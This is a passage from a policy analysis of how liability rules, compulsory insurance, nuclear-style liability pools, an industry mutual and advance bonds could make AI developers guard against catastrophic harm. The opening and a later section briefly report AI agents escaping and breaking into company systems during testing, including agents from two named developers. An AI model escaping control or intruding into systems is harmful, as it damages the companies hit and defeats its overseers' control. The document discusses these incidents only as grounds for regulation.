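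The comparison explains why legislators might want the Act to apply, but not whether it does. An escaped agent can harm people in the EU even if nobody has put the model on the market there, and the exemption seems to depend on whether somebody has. The Commission may have a better case if it argues that the developers also sell similar models in the EU, and that the break-ins reveal poor risk assessment for those models. It would then have to show that the faults in the tests also affected the models on sale.

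Weil's scheme would avoid this dispute. It covers training as well as release, and when an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company suffers the same loss whether or not the agent was part of a test. A fine that applied only to released models would not cover accidents during testing, when a developer may still be able to correct a dangerous model before customers use it.

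## Would compulsory insurance restore the incentive to take care?

An insurer can pay for harm that would bankrupt a developer, and it will charge a higher premium if it knows the developer is careless. A law requiring insurance could therefore make a judgment-proof company bear part of the cost of a disaster in advance. But the example developer would need about $607 billion of cover before its precautions paid for themselves, which is about thirty times as much as any company can buy. Smaller policies could still improve safety if insurers inspected developers and insisted on precautions.

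### How a premium can replace the missing liability

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two ways a law can put more money at stake. An asset requirement bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from a dangerous activity. An insurance requirement lets people with too few assets make up the difference with a policy.

In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance the person expects to pay only $1,000. A policy for $500,000 would cost $5,000 if the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The policy could also reward care. Lowering the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 in expected payments, but an insurer that sees the improvement can reduce the premium by $500.

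If insurers can observe care, a company behaves as though its insurance cover were added to its own assets. The example developer has $60 billion but needs about $667 billion at stake before its precautions pay for themselves, so it would have to insure about $607 billion. The next table assumes that premiums equal expected payouts. The last column includes the $54 million a year that the precautions save the company in expected losses of its own assets.

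| Cover | Yearly premium without precautions | Yearly premium with precautions | What the precautions save the company each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | $54 million |
| $300 million | $300,000 | $30,000 | $54.3 million |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $200,000 | $55.8 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $2 million | $72 million |
| $607 billion | $607 million | $61 million | $600 million |
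| $940 billion (all the harm the company can't pay for) | $940 million | $94 million | $900 million |

If the insurance covers the full harm, taking precautions saves the company exactly what they are worth to society, but with only $20 billion of cover, the company saves less than an eighth of what the precautions cost.

### When the insurer cannot see the precautions

All the premium savings in the table disappear if the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same price. Shavell shows that insurance can then weaken care in two ways, an effect known as moral hazard. The familiar one is that the insurer pays for harm the policyholder would otherwise have paid for. The other is that people who would go bankrupt with or without insurance have less left to lose once they have paid the premium. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with assets of 50 spends 2.49 on care because it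 reduces the expected loss by 2.50. If a premium takes even 1 of the 50, care reduces the expected loss by only 2.45, which is less than it costs, so the person stops taking care.

The second effect is tiny for the example developer. A premium of $940 million would leave it with about $59 billion, and the savings from its precautions would fall from $54 million to $53 million a year. Ordinary moral hazard is more worrying, because it affects accidents the company can afford. If the developer caused $20 billion of harm today, it would have to pay the full amount, so it has good reason to prevent such accidents. A policy that covered the $20 billion at a fixed price would remove that reason. Insurers normally guard against this by making the policyholder pay part of each loss.

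Even a fixed premium can discourage a company from doing something too dangerous. In an earlier example, a model would earn its developer $500 million a year but cost society at least $700 million. The developer would release it without insurance, but not if the law required full cover at $940 million a year. However, the same premium would also stop the release of a model that earned $800 million, which would be worth releasing with precautions.

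### Which companies would be shut out

A requirement to hold assets or buy insurance can exclude people whose activity does more good than harm, because they are too poor to meet it. Insurance usually excludes fewer of them than an asset requirement. Shavell describes an activity with a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, which is worth 15 to some people and 5 to others. The expected harm is 10, so only the first group should take part. An asset requirement of 50 keeps out the second group, but also everyone in the first group who owns less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs 10, so anyone in the first group who has 10 can take part. The second group stays out because the premium exceeds the benefit.

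Shavell expects this problem to be smaller for firms, since they can borrow against future profits to pay the premium. He therefore favors requiring firms to insure for the full harm when insurers can observe their care. If insurers cannot, an asset requirement may work better. For AI, that requirement would have to be enormous. Setting it at $667 billion would exclude every AI start-up and perhaps Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon too, since Trout puts their net assets in the hundreds of billions each.

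The case for a requirement also depends on who the victims are. An earlier version of the work, Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements* (2002), found that such requirements generally do more harm than good when a firm endangers only its own customers. Customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which already gives the firm a reason to make it safer. Strangers have no such influence, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably be strangers to the developer. The case for a requirement is therefore stronger for catastrophic risks than for a chatbot that gives its users bad advice.

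### Precautions that make a disaster smaller

Shavell's model concerns care that makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework it for care that makes accidents less severe, and find that care then becomes all or nothing. An injurer takes full care if its assets are at least

*h*\* + *x*\* / *p*

and otherwise takes none. Here *h*\* is the harm that remains with proper care, *x*\* is the cost of that care, and *p* is the chance of an accident, which care does not change.

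Suppose the emergency shutdown system would cost the example developer $100 million a year and limit the damage to $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. With a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000, the threshold for installing it is $200 billion + $100 billion = $300 billion. A company with $299 billion would not install the system, because it would expect to lose $299 million a year without it and $300 million a year with it, including the system's cost.

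This changes the advice to legislators. In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm, because a company that can pay for nearly all the harm takes nearly the right amount of care. Kim and Koh show that it can be best to exclude every company that would take no care, even if this means requiring more assets than the harm a careful company would cause. They also find that the requirement should generally be stricter if companies can meet it with insurance. For the shutdown system, raising the required total from $80 billion to $280 billion would achieve nothing, but $300 billion would be enough.

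However, their result for insurance depends on an unusual policy. Under it, the insurer pays a fixed sum after an accident, and an injurer who has limited the damage keeps whatever is left after paying the victims. An ordinary liability insurer pays only what the policyholder owes, so it would receive much of the benefit of the shutdown system. The developer would have reason to install the system only if the insurer noticed it and reduced the premium enough.

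### Could insurers provide the cover?

According to Trout, the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are for a few billion dollars, and no company has more than about $20 billion of cover in total. In 2023, American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they already expected to pay out. A $607 billion policy for one developer could use up more than half of that surplus, which also backs the country's home, car and business insurance. Hurricane Katrina in 2005, usually ranked as the costliest insured disaster, cost insurers roughly $100 billion in today's money.

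Price would also be a problem. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes at a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the policy's limit, the most the insurer would pay. At 6%, $607 billion of cover would cost the example developer $36 billion a year, about nine-tenths of its revenue. Insurers would charge this much because they have little to base a price on. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the main obstacle, since insurers normally estimate future losses from similar past events.

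Anthropic warns investors in its share-offering documents that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### What developers and their customers can buy

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that supply models. If the example developer had a $300 million policy at a fair price, taking its precautions would lower the premium by $270,000 a year.

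Developers' ordinary business insurance adds little protection against catastrophes. Trout expects that, for now, it covers most small accidents, but almost all policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, which include several of the disasters people fear most from AI.

Insurers are now excluding smaller AI risks too, mainly from the policies of businesses that use AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Together they apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies and those that protect company directors. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and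 Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80% of these requests.

Insurers are allowed to use the exclusions, but in July 2026 an executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many were adopting them. Many policies still don't mention AI, so they may cover it by accident, which insurers call "silent" cover. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market split over coverage, with no clear standard yet.

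Specialized insurers are filling part of the gap. Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla and Corgi sell separate AI policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS. Those limits may be enough for a business whose chatbot misleads a customer, but the largest of these policies would cover one twenty-thousandth of the damage in the example developer's catastrophe.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants the government to help the AI insurance market grow. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to make insurance "an accelerator, not a brake" on the use of AI. That goal can conflict with making developers careful. If a government held premiums below the level the risk justified, companies would use more AI and have less reason to make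 it safe.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they only price it

Besides setting a premium, an insurer can inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it takes certain precautions, and fund safety research. It often has a commercial reason to do so. As Trout explains in a post for LawAI, lower risks let an insurer attract customers with lower premiums, and once it has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing losses.

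The record across industries is mixed. Trout's paper describes how car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study of American drivers, those who let insurers monitor their driving for a possible discount became 30% safer. But a 2004 study of traffic deaths found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on helping them avoid lawsuits, which is cheaper than improving the workplace.

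Cyber insurance shows that insurers can price a risk well without reducing it much. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers had charged enough that their payouts that year came to only about a third of their premiums. But the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, argues in a comment to the US Treasury that cyber insurance is not improving companies' security (FDD (2026)). Insurers have done worse with dangers they did not foresee, and suffered heavy losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic.

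Trout concludes from such cases that insurers reduce risk most when a few large companies buy the policies, because inspecting each one is then worth the expense. Insurers also do more to reduce risk when losses are large and rare, because the first disaster could ruin them before they learn the right price from claims. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, especially if they are mutuals, which their policyholders own. An insurer with few competitors has more reason to pay for research, because fewer rivals can use the results to undercut it.

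The leading AI developers fit the first two conditions well. The remaining difficulty is knowledge, since most people who understand advanced AI work for the developers. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout accepts that this will be hard but points out that insurers can still charge companies with larger operations more and require simple protections, just as cyber insurers require a second proof of identity at login. In Shavell's terms, the premium would then affect how much AI a company sells more than how carefully it builds it.

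### A mandate for the largest developers

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require developers to buy insurance. Trout thinks legislators should require it, but warns that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If many companies had to buy policies of around $100 million for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn from claims as they arrived.

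Large developers would probably set up a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, instead of using an outside insurer. OpenAI has considered one. A captive that holds only its parent's money adds nothing to what victims can collect, and nobody outside the company examines the risk.

Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, covering a list of named catastrophes with limits of about $2 billion or more. Developers could not use captives (insurers they own themselves) and would have to buy from a financially strong insurer. Policies could not exclude biological harm, nuclear harm or failures of critical infrastructure. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would have to press developers to found a mutual insurer or force insurers to form a joint pool.

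Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from a larger market for AI insurance. He discloses the connection and reports that the company did not fund the research. He also rejects the broad mandate that would create the most customers.

A $2 billion policy would do almost nothing about the judgment-proof problem. The example developer's $600 million precautions would reduce a fairly priced premium by only $1.8 million a year, and the insurer would have little reason of its own to require them. Even if the insurer charged 10% of the policy limit and gave careful companies a 90% discount, the developer would save $180 million a year, less than a third of what the precautions cost.

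But Trout's case rests mainly on other failings. Founders may be too optimistic, rivals may release models early to win customers, and no company wants to pay for safety research that its competitors can use. A specialized insurer could correct some of these failings by making managers answer questions about catastrophes and by sharing the cost of research. Trout also expects precautions against a $2 billion accident to reduce the risk of worse ones. This is plausible for protection against theft, which prevents both small and large misuse, but less so for a precaution that matters only once a model becomes far more capable, because the insurer would save almost nothing by demanding it.

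### Insurance depends on liability

A liability insurer pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If courts would not hold a developer responsible for a disaster, the insurer has no loss to prevent and no reason to charge for the risk. If victims of the trillion-dollar catastrophe had a 25% chance of proving their case, precautions would save the example developer only $225 million a year, even with full cover. The precautions would be worth their cost only if victims had at least a two-thirds chance of winning.

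Proving a case against the developer could be difficult if a criminal used the model to cause the harm, or if nobody could show which precaution the developer should have taken. Weil's proposal combines compulsory insurance with strict liability, which would remove the need to identify a missed precaution. Trout also prefers strict liability, because under negligence an insurer can save money by helping its customers win in court instead of helping them prevent accidents.

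A negligence rule could also undermine Trout's plan for a single specialized insurer. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. If one insurer covered every leading developer, research that raised the industry's standards could help victims win lawsuits against any developer that fell behind, and the insurer would have to pay. The insurer would therefore have a reason to bring the most careless developers up to the existing standard, but less reason to raise it.

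## What do nuclear liability pools offer as a model for AI?

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a small group of companies against a disaster that none of them could pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy insurance and help pay for one another's accidents, up to about $16.3 billion. That is less than a fifth of what the Fukushima accident cost, and less than 2% of the damage in the example developer's catastrophe. AI developers could learn more from how reactor owners inspect one another. But the owners began these inspections only after a serious accident, and they had little reason to fear losing customers to each other.

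### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Trout recounts that in the early days of nuclear power, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. The Price-Anderson Act was partly a response to this. It makes a reactor's owner responsible for all the damage an accident does to the public, even if a supplier's faulty equipment caused the accident, so victims have only one company to sue. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences, which leaves victims with much less to prove.

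The money comes in layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at one reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | A pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Payments collected after the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
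| A 5% surcharge on those payments | The same owners | about $750 million |
| Anything above the limit | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million for each reactor, including the damaged one. To protect the owners' finances, the law caps payments at $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims of a larger accident might wait more than six years for all the money.

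The owners owe nothing above the limit. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the act doesn't specify a funding source.

Nuclear liability insurance is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average premium for a site with one reactor as $1.1 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $500 million in cover. Insurers quoted Trout 6 to 10% of cover for AI catastrophes.

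### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 led to the largest payout so far. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers paid evacuees' living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the payout totaled about $71 million, including legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million in insurance then available.

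No American accident has cost enough for the other reactor owners to have to contribute, but one as costly as the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan would. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, a similar accident in the United States would trigger three rounds of payments and raise the limit to $47.8 billion. Owners would owe almost $500 million for each reactor they own, and victims would still be about $42 billion short.

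Price-Anderson has worked well for accidents that a large utility could have paid for on its own. Its main provision, which makes the whole industry pay for a disaster, has never been tested.

### Why reactor owners inspect one another

A reactor owner that might have to pay $166 million per reactor for someone else's carelessness has a reason to prevent it. Reddy, in a blog post on AI liability, says this is partly why the industry founded its safety institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The timing casts doubt on that explanation. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but as Trout points out, owners created neither an effective safety body nor a mutual insurer until after Three Mile Island. Apparently, the risk of a payment they would probably never have to make was not enough to get them to act.

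The accident gave owners a more immediate reason. It turned much of the public against nuclear power, brought stricter regulation and hurt the profits of companies that had done nothing wrong. Owners realized they were "hostages of each other", a phrase the political scientist Joseph Rees later used as the title of a book about them.

INPO inspects plants, grades them and tells their owners what to improve. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance gives owners another reason to comply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the owners control, now sells this insurance, and it accepts only members of INPO. NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. A company that shut out the inspectors could lose its insurance and then its licence.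 In one case, INPO took warnings to a company's board and the regulator after managers had ignored them, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing details about both companies started to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the settlement kept further details from the public and possibly from engineers who could have learned from them.

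Rees, in his book, and John Gudgel, in a 2022 dissertation, both judge INPO to be effective, but no one has run anything like a controlled test of its inspections or of NEIL's premiums. The accident record is consistent with a large improvement in safety. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to estimate how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core, which was once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000, but a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. In the more than 45 years since Three Mile Island, about a hundred American reactors have run without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate, there would have been about 11. Reactors have probably become much safer, but stricter government rules could explain this just as well as peer inspection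 does.

### Is the limit on liability a subsidy?

Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners don't have to insure against damage above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value at about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. For today's 95 reactors, these estimates range from $57 million to $2.1 billion a year in total.

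Estimates of the subsidy depend on how likely a very large accident is. A reactor accident that did $90 billion of damage would exceed the limit by about $74 billion. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 a year, insuring the excess at a fair price would cost $7.4 million a year. At 1 in 100,000, it would cost $740,000. An AI developer's subsidy would be even harder to estimate, since the chance of a catastrophe is less certain.

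Whether the liability limit makes owners less careful depends on what they could lose without it. A utility with $2 billion in assets could never pay $16.3 billion, so the scheme gives victims more than they could have collected from the utility, while protecting little of its wealth. A utility with $50 billion could lose all of it in an unlimited lawsuit, but under Price-Anderson it owes at most $166 million per reactor for each accident. The limit therefore weakens care most among the richest companies, which the leading AI developers resemble. Reactor owners also have a reason for care that AI developers may lack, because a meltdown destroys an expensive plant, while a model that helped someone cause a disaster may still work perfectly.

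### Strict, exclusive and limited liability for AI

Trout wants similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for the harm, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap their liability well above what they could pay themselves, and compulsory insurance would cover the rest.

Exclusive liability would let insurers concentrate their limited funds on developers instead of spreading them across every company involved. Trout also expects developers to have the most control over the risk as models become more autonomous. But a nuclear plant has one operator, whereas millions of customers decide how to use an AI model. If a power company connected a model to its control systems without basic safeguards, and only the developer had to pay for the resulting blackout, the power company would have less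 reason to be careful. The developer could restrict what customers do with its models, but it could hardly check every customer.

The example developer would take its $600 million precautions only if the cap were at least $667 billion. Under a $200 billion cap, they would save it only $180 million a year. This is a counterexample to Trout's argument that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. The argument works better for precautions that are cheap compared with the risk they remove, since a developer would already take those under a lower cap.

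*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The pool would cover smaller, recurring losses, and the government would reinsure rare catastrophes. In the nuclear arrangement, the industry's shared payments are instead for rare disasters. Developers would learn from regular claims which of their rivals were careless, but the government would bear most of the risk of harms too large for any company to pay.

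### The state as insurer of last resort

For losses too large for any insurer or pool to cover, Trout proposes that the government insure developers and charge a fee for each large training run. The developer would pay the fee before any harm occurred, so it would have a reason to reduce the risk even if nobody could pay for the disaster itself. If the risk is human extinction, the government could not pay either, and the fee would be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium.

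A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and a survey of experts would estimate how likely each disaster is. The survey would include developers, but most respondents would be independent experts. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer, predicts what the others will say, and earns a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to put the yearly chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but 25% do, that 25% earn the bonus. This rewards honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion, so each expert can expect their true opinion to be more common than others predict.

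Developers would still want to understate their own risks. Trout suggests excluding a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and heavily fining developers that coordinate their answers. But the method rewards honesty and effort, not accuracy, because nobody can check the accuracy of an estimate for a disaster that has never happened. If most experts share a mistaken belief, the fee will be wrong.

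For the example developer, an accurate fee would be $1 billion a year without precautions and $100 million with them. The $900 million difference would easily justify spending $600 million on precautions, and the company could pay either fee out of its revenue. But this works only if the fee falls when the developer takes precautions. Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not lower them. His own proposal could repeat this mistake, because it bases the fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and his sample survey question is about the risk from a model of a given size. Two developers that trained equally large models would pay the same, however careful they were, unless the survey also covered each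 company's safeguards.

Trout would spend the revenue on safety research that developers help to choose. The government would contribute more to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula for this kind of matching, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would get another $12 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This would favour research that benefits the whole industry.

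### From shared liability to an AI mutual

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the government instead make leading developers responsible for one another, so that if one can't pay for a catastrophe, the others cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares. A formula could estimate these shares from figures such as each company's computing and AI revenue.

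Suppose five companies like the example developer had to do this. Together they own $300 billion, or 30% of the possible harm. One company's precautions would reduce the group's expected payments by $270 million a year, which is five times what that company saves alone but less than half of what the precautions cost. The group would need 12 such companies for the savings to cover the cost. Shared liability could still lead companies to take cheaper precautions. If the same reduction in risk cost $200 million a year, one developer wouldn't pay for it alone, but its four rivals would together save $216 million and have good reason to insist on it.

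Nuclear owners had a similar arrangement before Three Mile Island and did little with it. A mutual insurer might work better because members pay premiums every year, so a rival's carelessness costs them money before any accident. In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani proposed one for the leading AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. Trout et al. argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped for this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements negotiated by lawyers rather than an expert investigation into what went wrong.

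In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and colleagues pointed to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick construction and spread advice on preventing fires. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so it would probably charge developers less than Trout's alternative, a compulsory pool of insurance companies.

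Kvist and Trout both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company combines AI insurance with its own safety standard and has raised $40 million. A developer-owned mutual might take some of its potential business, but the company could also profit by selling standards and inspections to the mutual.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

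When a utility shut down a reactor for repairs in 1979, its customers usually couldn't switch to another company. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to the rival whose engineers recommended the delay. Those engineers might also learn trade secrets during an inspection. These problems don't necessarily rule out a mutual for AI developers, since, as Friedman notes, large American law firms compete fiercely and still own mutuals that insure them against malpractice claims. But a law firm doesn't have to give up a $5 billion product launch to follow good practice, and an AI developer might.

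The small number of AI developers makes inspection easier but payment harder. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3 billion from each of five developers. Those developers might also be in trouble at the same time, because a method of bypassing one model's safeguards may work on several others, whereas a nuclear accident usually affects one site. The break-ins of summer 2026, for example, involved agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. After a catastrophe, investors might abandon the whole industry, and five developers trying to sell their chips at once would get much less than $60 billion each.

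AI insurers have few accidents to learn from. Nuclear insurers had few too, but their engineers could inspect similar plants that changed slowly over decades, whereas an assessment of an AI model may be out of date within months. Daniel Carpenter, in AI Frontiers, suggests borrowing a method from American terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. At least 90% of the relevant insurers have responded, and most have been required to since 2017. The same exercise for AI could show how much insurers would lose in a disaster, including under policies that don't mention AI, but it would help much less in estimating how likely the disaster is.

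Cooperation on safety could also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree to limit the development of more powerful models. A mutual could produce a similar limit by refusing to insure models above a certain level of risk. If insurance were compulsory, the refusal would keep those models off the market, which might improve safety but would also let established developers block a new competitor. Trout thinks a law requiring insurance could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. Such a law should probably give an independent regulator the final decision on any refusal, so that companies could share evidence of danger without deciding which rivals may operate.

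## Would bonds posted in advance work better?

A company that posts a bond hands over money or a guarantee in advance and gets it back if it keeps to agreed terms, whereas reactor owners pay for one another's accidents only after they happen. For the example developer, a bond against breaking a safety rule would cost about $60 million a year and make the penalty much easier to collect, but a bond against the trillion-dollar catastrophe itself would cost most of the company's revenue.

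### How a bond works

Mining companies often have to post a bond before they dig. *Using environmental bonds to regulate the risks of GM crops* (Mooney and Gerard, 2003) explains that the regulator releases the bond once the company shows it has restored the land. If the company doesn't restore the land, the regulator keeps the money and uses it for the repairs.

The simplest bond is cash in an escrow account, which the company can't touch until the regulator agrees. If the account earns 5% a year and the company could earn 10% by investing the money in its own business, the bond costs the company 5% of the deposit each year.

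A company can also buy a guarantee from a surety company, typically for 1 to 5% of the bond's value each year. If the company breaks the terms, the surety pays the regulator and then claims the money back from the company, whereas an insurer would normally bear the loss. A surety loses money mainly when its customer is insolvent, so it has reason to check the customer's finances and record before issuing the guarantee. The guarantee counts as a liability in the customer's accounts, which can make borrowing harder.

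American regulators also accept other forms of security, including bank letters of credit, according to Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*. Most programs also let a wealthy company vouch for itself by showing it has enough assets and a good credit rating. This costs the company almost nothing, but it sets no money aside.

### A deposit against unknown dangers

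The idea resembles the deposit on a glass bottle. In the early 1970s the economists Robert Solow and Edwin Mills separately proposed a fee on materials, equal to the damage they would do if someone disposed of them in the most harmful way. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, extended the idea to activities so new that nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster. The size of the bond would depend on

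*E* + *C*

where *E* is the expected damage from the familiar parts of the activity and *C* is the worst believable damage from the new parts. Probability reduces *E* but not *C*, because there is no record from which to estimate it. A disaster that people can't dismiss therefore counts in full, however unlikely it may be.

The regulator would revise the bond as new evidence came in, which gives the company a reason to investigate the danger. Suppose the example developer has a new model that would earn $500 million a year. If a bond costs 5% of its value a year, the release would lose money with any bond above $10 billion. If the regulator demands $20 billion, the developer will either abandon the model or pay for research that might justify a smaller bond. Once the model is on sale, every $1 billion off the bond saves $50 million a year. Perrings would also use the interest on the bond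 to pay for public research, which is important because, as Perrings concedes, company-funded research tends to understate the dangers.

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest possible damage. The company would get it back, with part of the interest, only by proving that the damage had not happened and would not happen. This would shift the burden of proof from the public to the company. A mining company can meet that burden by showing an inspector the restored land. It is hard to see how an AI developer could prove that nobody will ever cause a disaster with its model, so it might never get its money back.

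### Why a bond against catastrophe would be too large

The precautions are worth their cost to the example developer only if it stands to lose at least about $667 billion. A bond of that size would cost $33 billion a year, more than four-fifths of the company's revenue. Costanza and Perrings' rule would require a $1 trillion bond, which would cost $50 billion a year, more than the company's entire revenue.

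The company has only $60 billion, so it couldn't post such a bond from its own money. Posting that $60 billion would give it little extra reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would already cost it everything it owns. The bond would mainly stop the owners from withdrawing the money beforehand or promising it to lenders, as the New York taxi owners did.

A surety's guarantee for the remaining $607 billion has a similar weakness. After the catastrophe, the surety would have to pay but could recover nothing from a bankrupt developer. The surety would in effect be an insurer, so the developer would benefit from taking precautions only if they lowered its premium.

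Economists have studied why employers rarely ask workers for a deposit that the workers would lose for shirking. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) applies that research to pollution and identifies three obstacles: moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions. Moral hazard can affect the holder of the bond as well as the company that posts it. An employer holding a worker's deposit has a reason to find fault with the work, and a regulator that could spend forfeited bonds might have a similar reason to find fault with the company.

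In 1993 the same three economists drew on coal mining to list seven conditions that favor bonds. Mooney and Gerard summarize these conditions, and the next table applies them to AI.

| Condition | Bond lost in a catastrophe | Bond lost for skipping a required test |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the damage is known | No | Not needed, because the bond can be based on the savings |
| Damage is easy to detect | Yes, but its cause may not be | Often, if the developer must submit a report |
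| Few parties are involved | Yes, among leading developers | Yes, among leading developers |
| The bond has a fixed end date | No | Yes, if acceptance of the test ends it |
| Both sides agree what counts as a breach | Difficult | Easier for whether a test took place than for whether it was good enough |
| The bond is small compared with the company's assets | No, it is 11 times the example developer's | Yes, it is 2% of them |
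| The effects are reversible | No | Usually, if the developer hasn't released the model |

### What a bond adds to a fine

To deter the example developer from skipping its precautions, a bond, like a fine, has to outweigh the money saved by skipping them. With a 50% chance of a penalty, the bond must be at least $1.2 billion. Posting it in cash would cost the company $60 million a year, and a surety's guarantee would cost between $12 million and $60 million.

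With a bond, the authority would already have the money, or a promise from someone able to pay. Ireland, by contrast, is still waiting for nearly all of its data-protection fines. A bond would also still be available if a developer skipped its tests because it was running out of money and then went bankrupt.

Bonds would also make long appeals less attractive. Suppose a company that obeys the rule gets its cash bond back after a year, while one under investigation has to wait. The refund is $1.26 billion, including interest, which was worth about $1.15 billion when the company posted the bond. A company that loses its case never gets that refund, even if the case takes eight years. With a 50% chance of losing the bond, the expected penalty is worth about $570 million, twice the $280 million for a fine of the same size paid after eight years.

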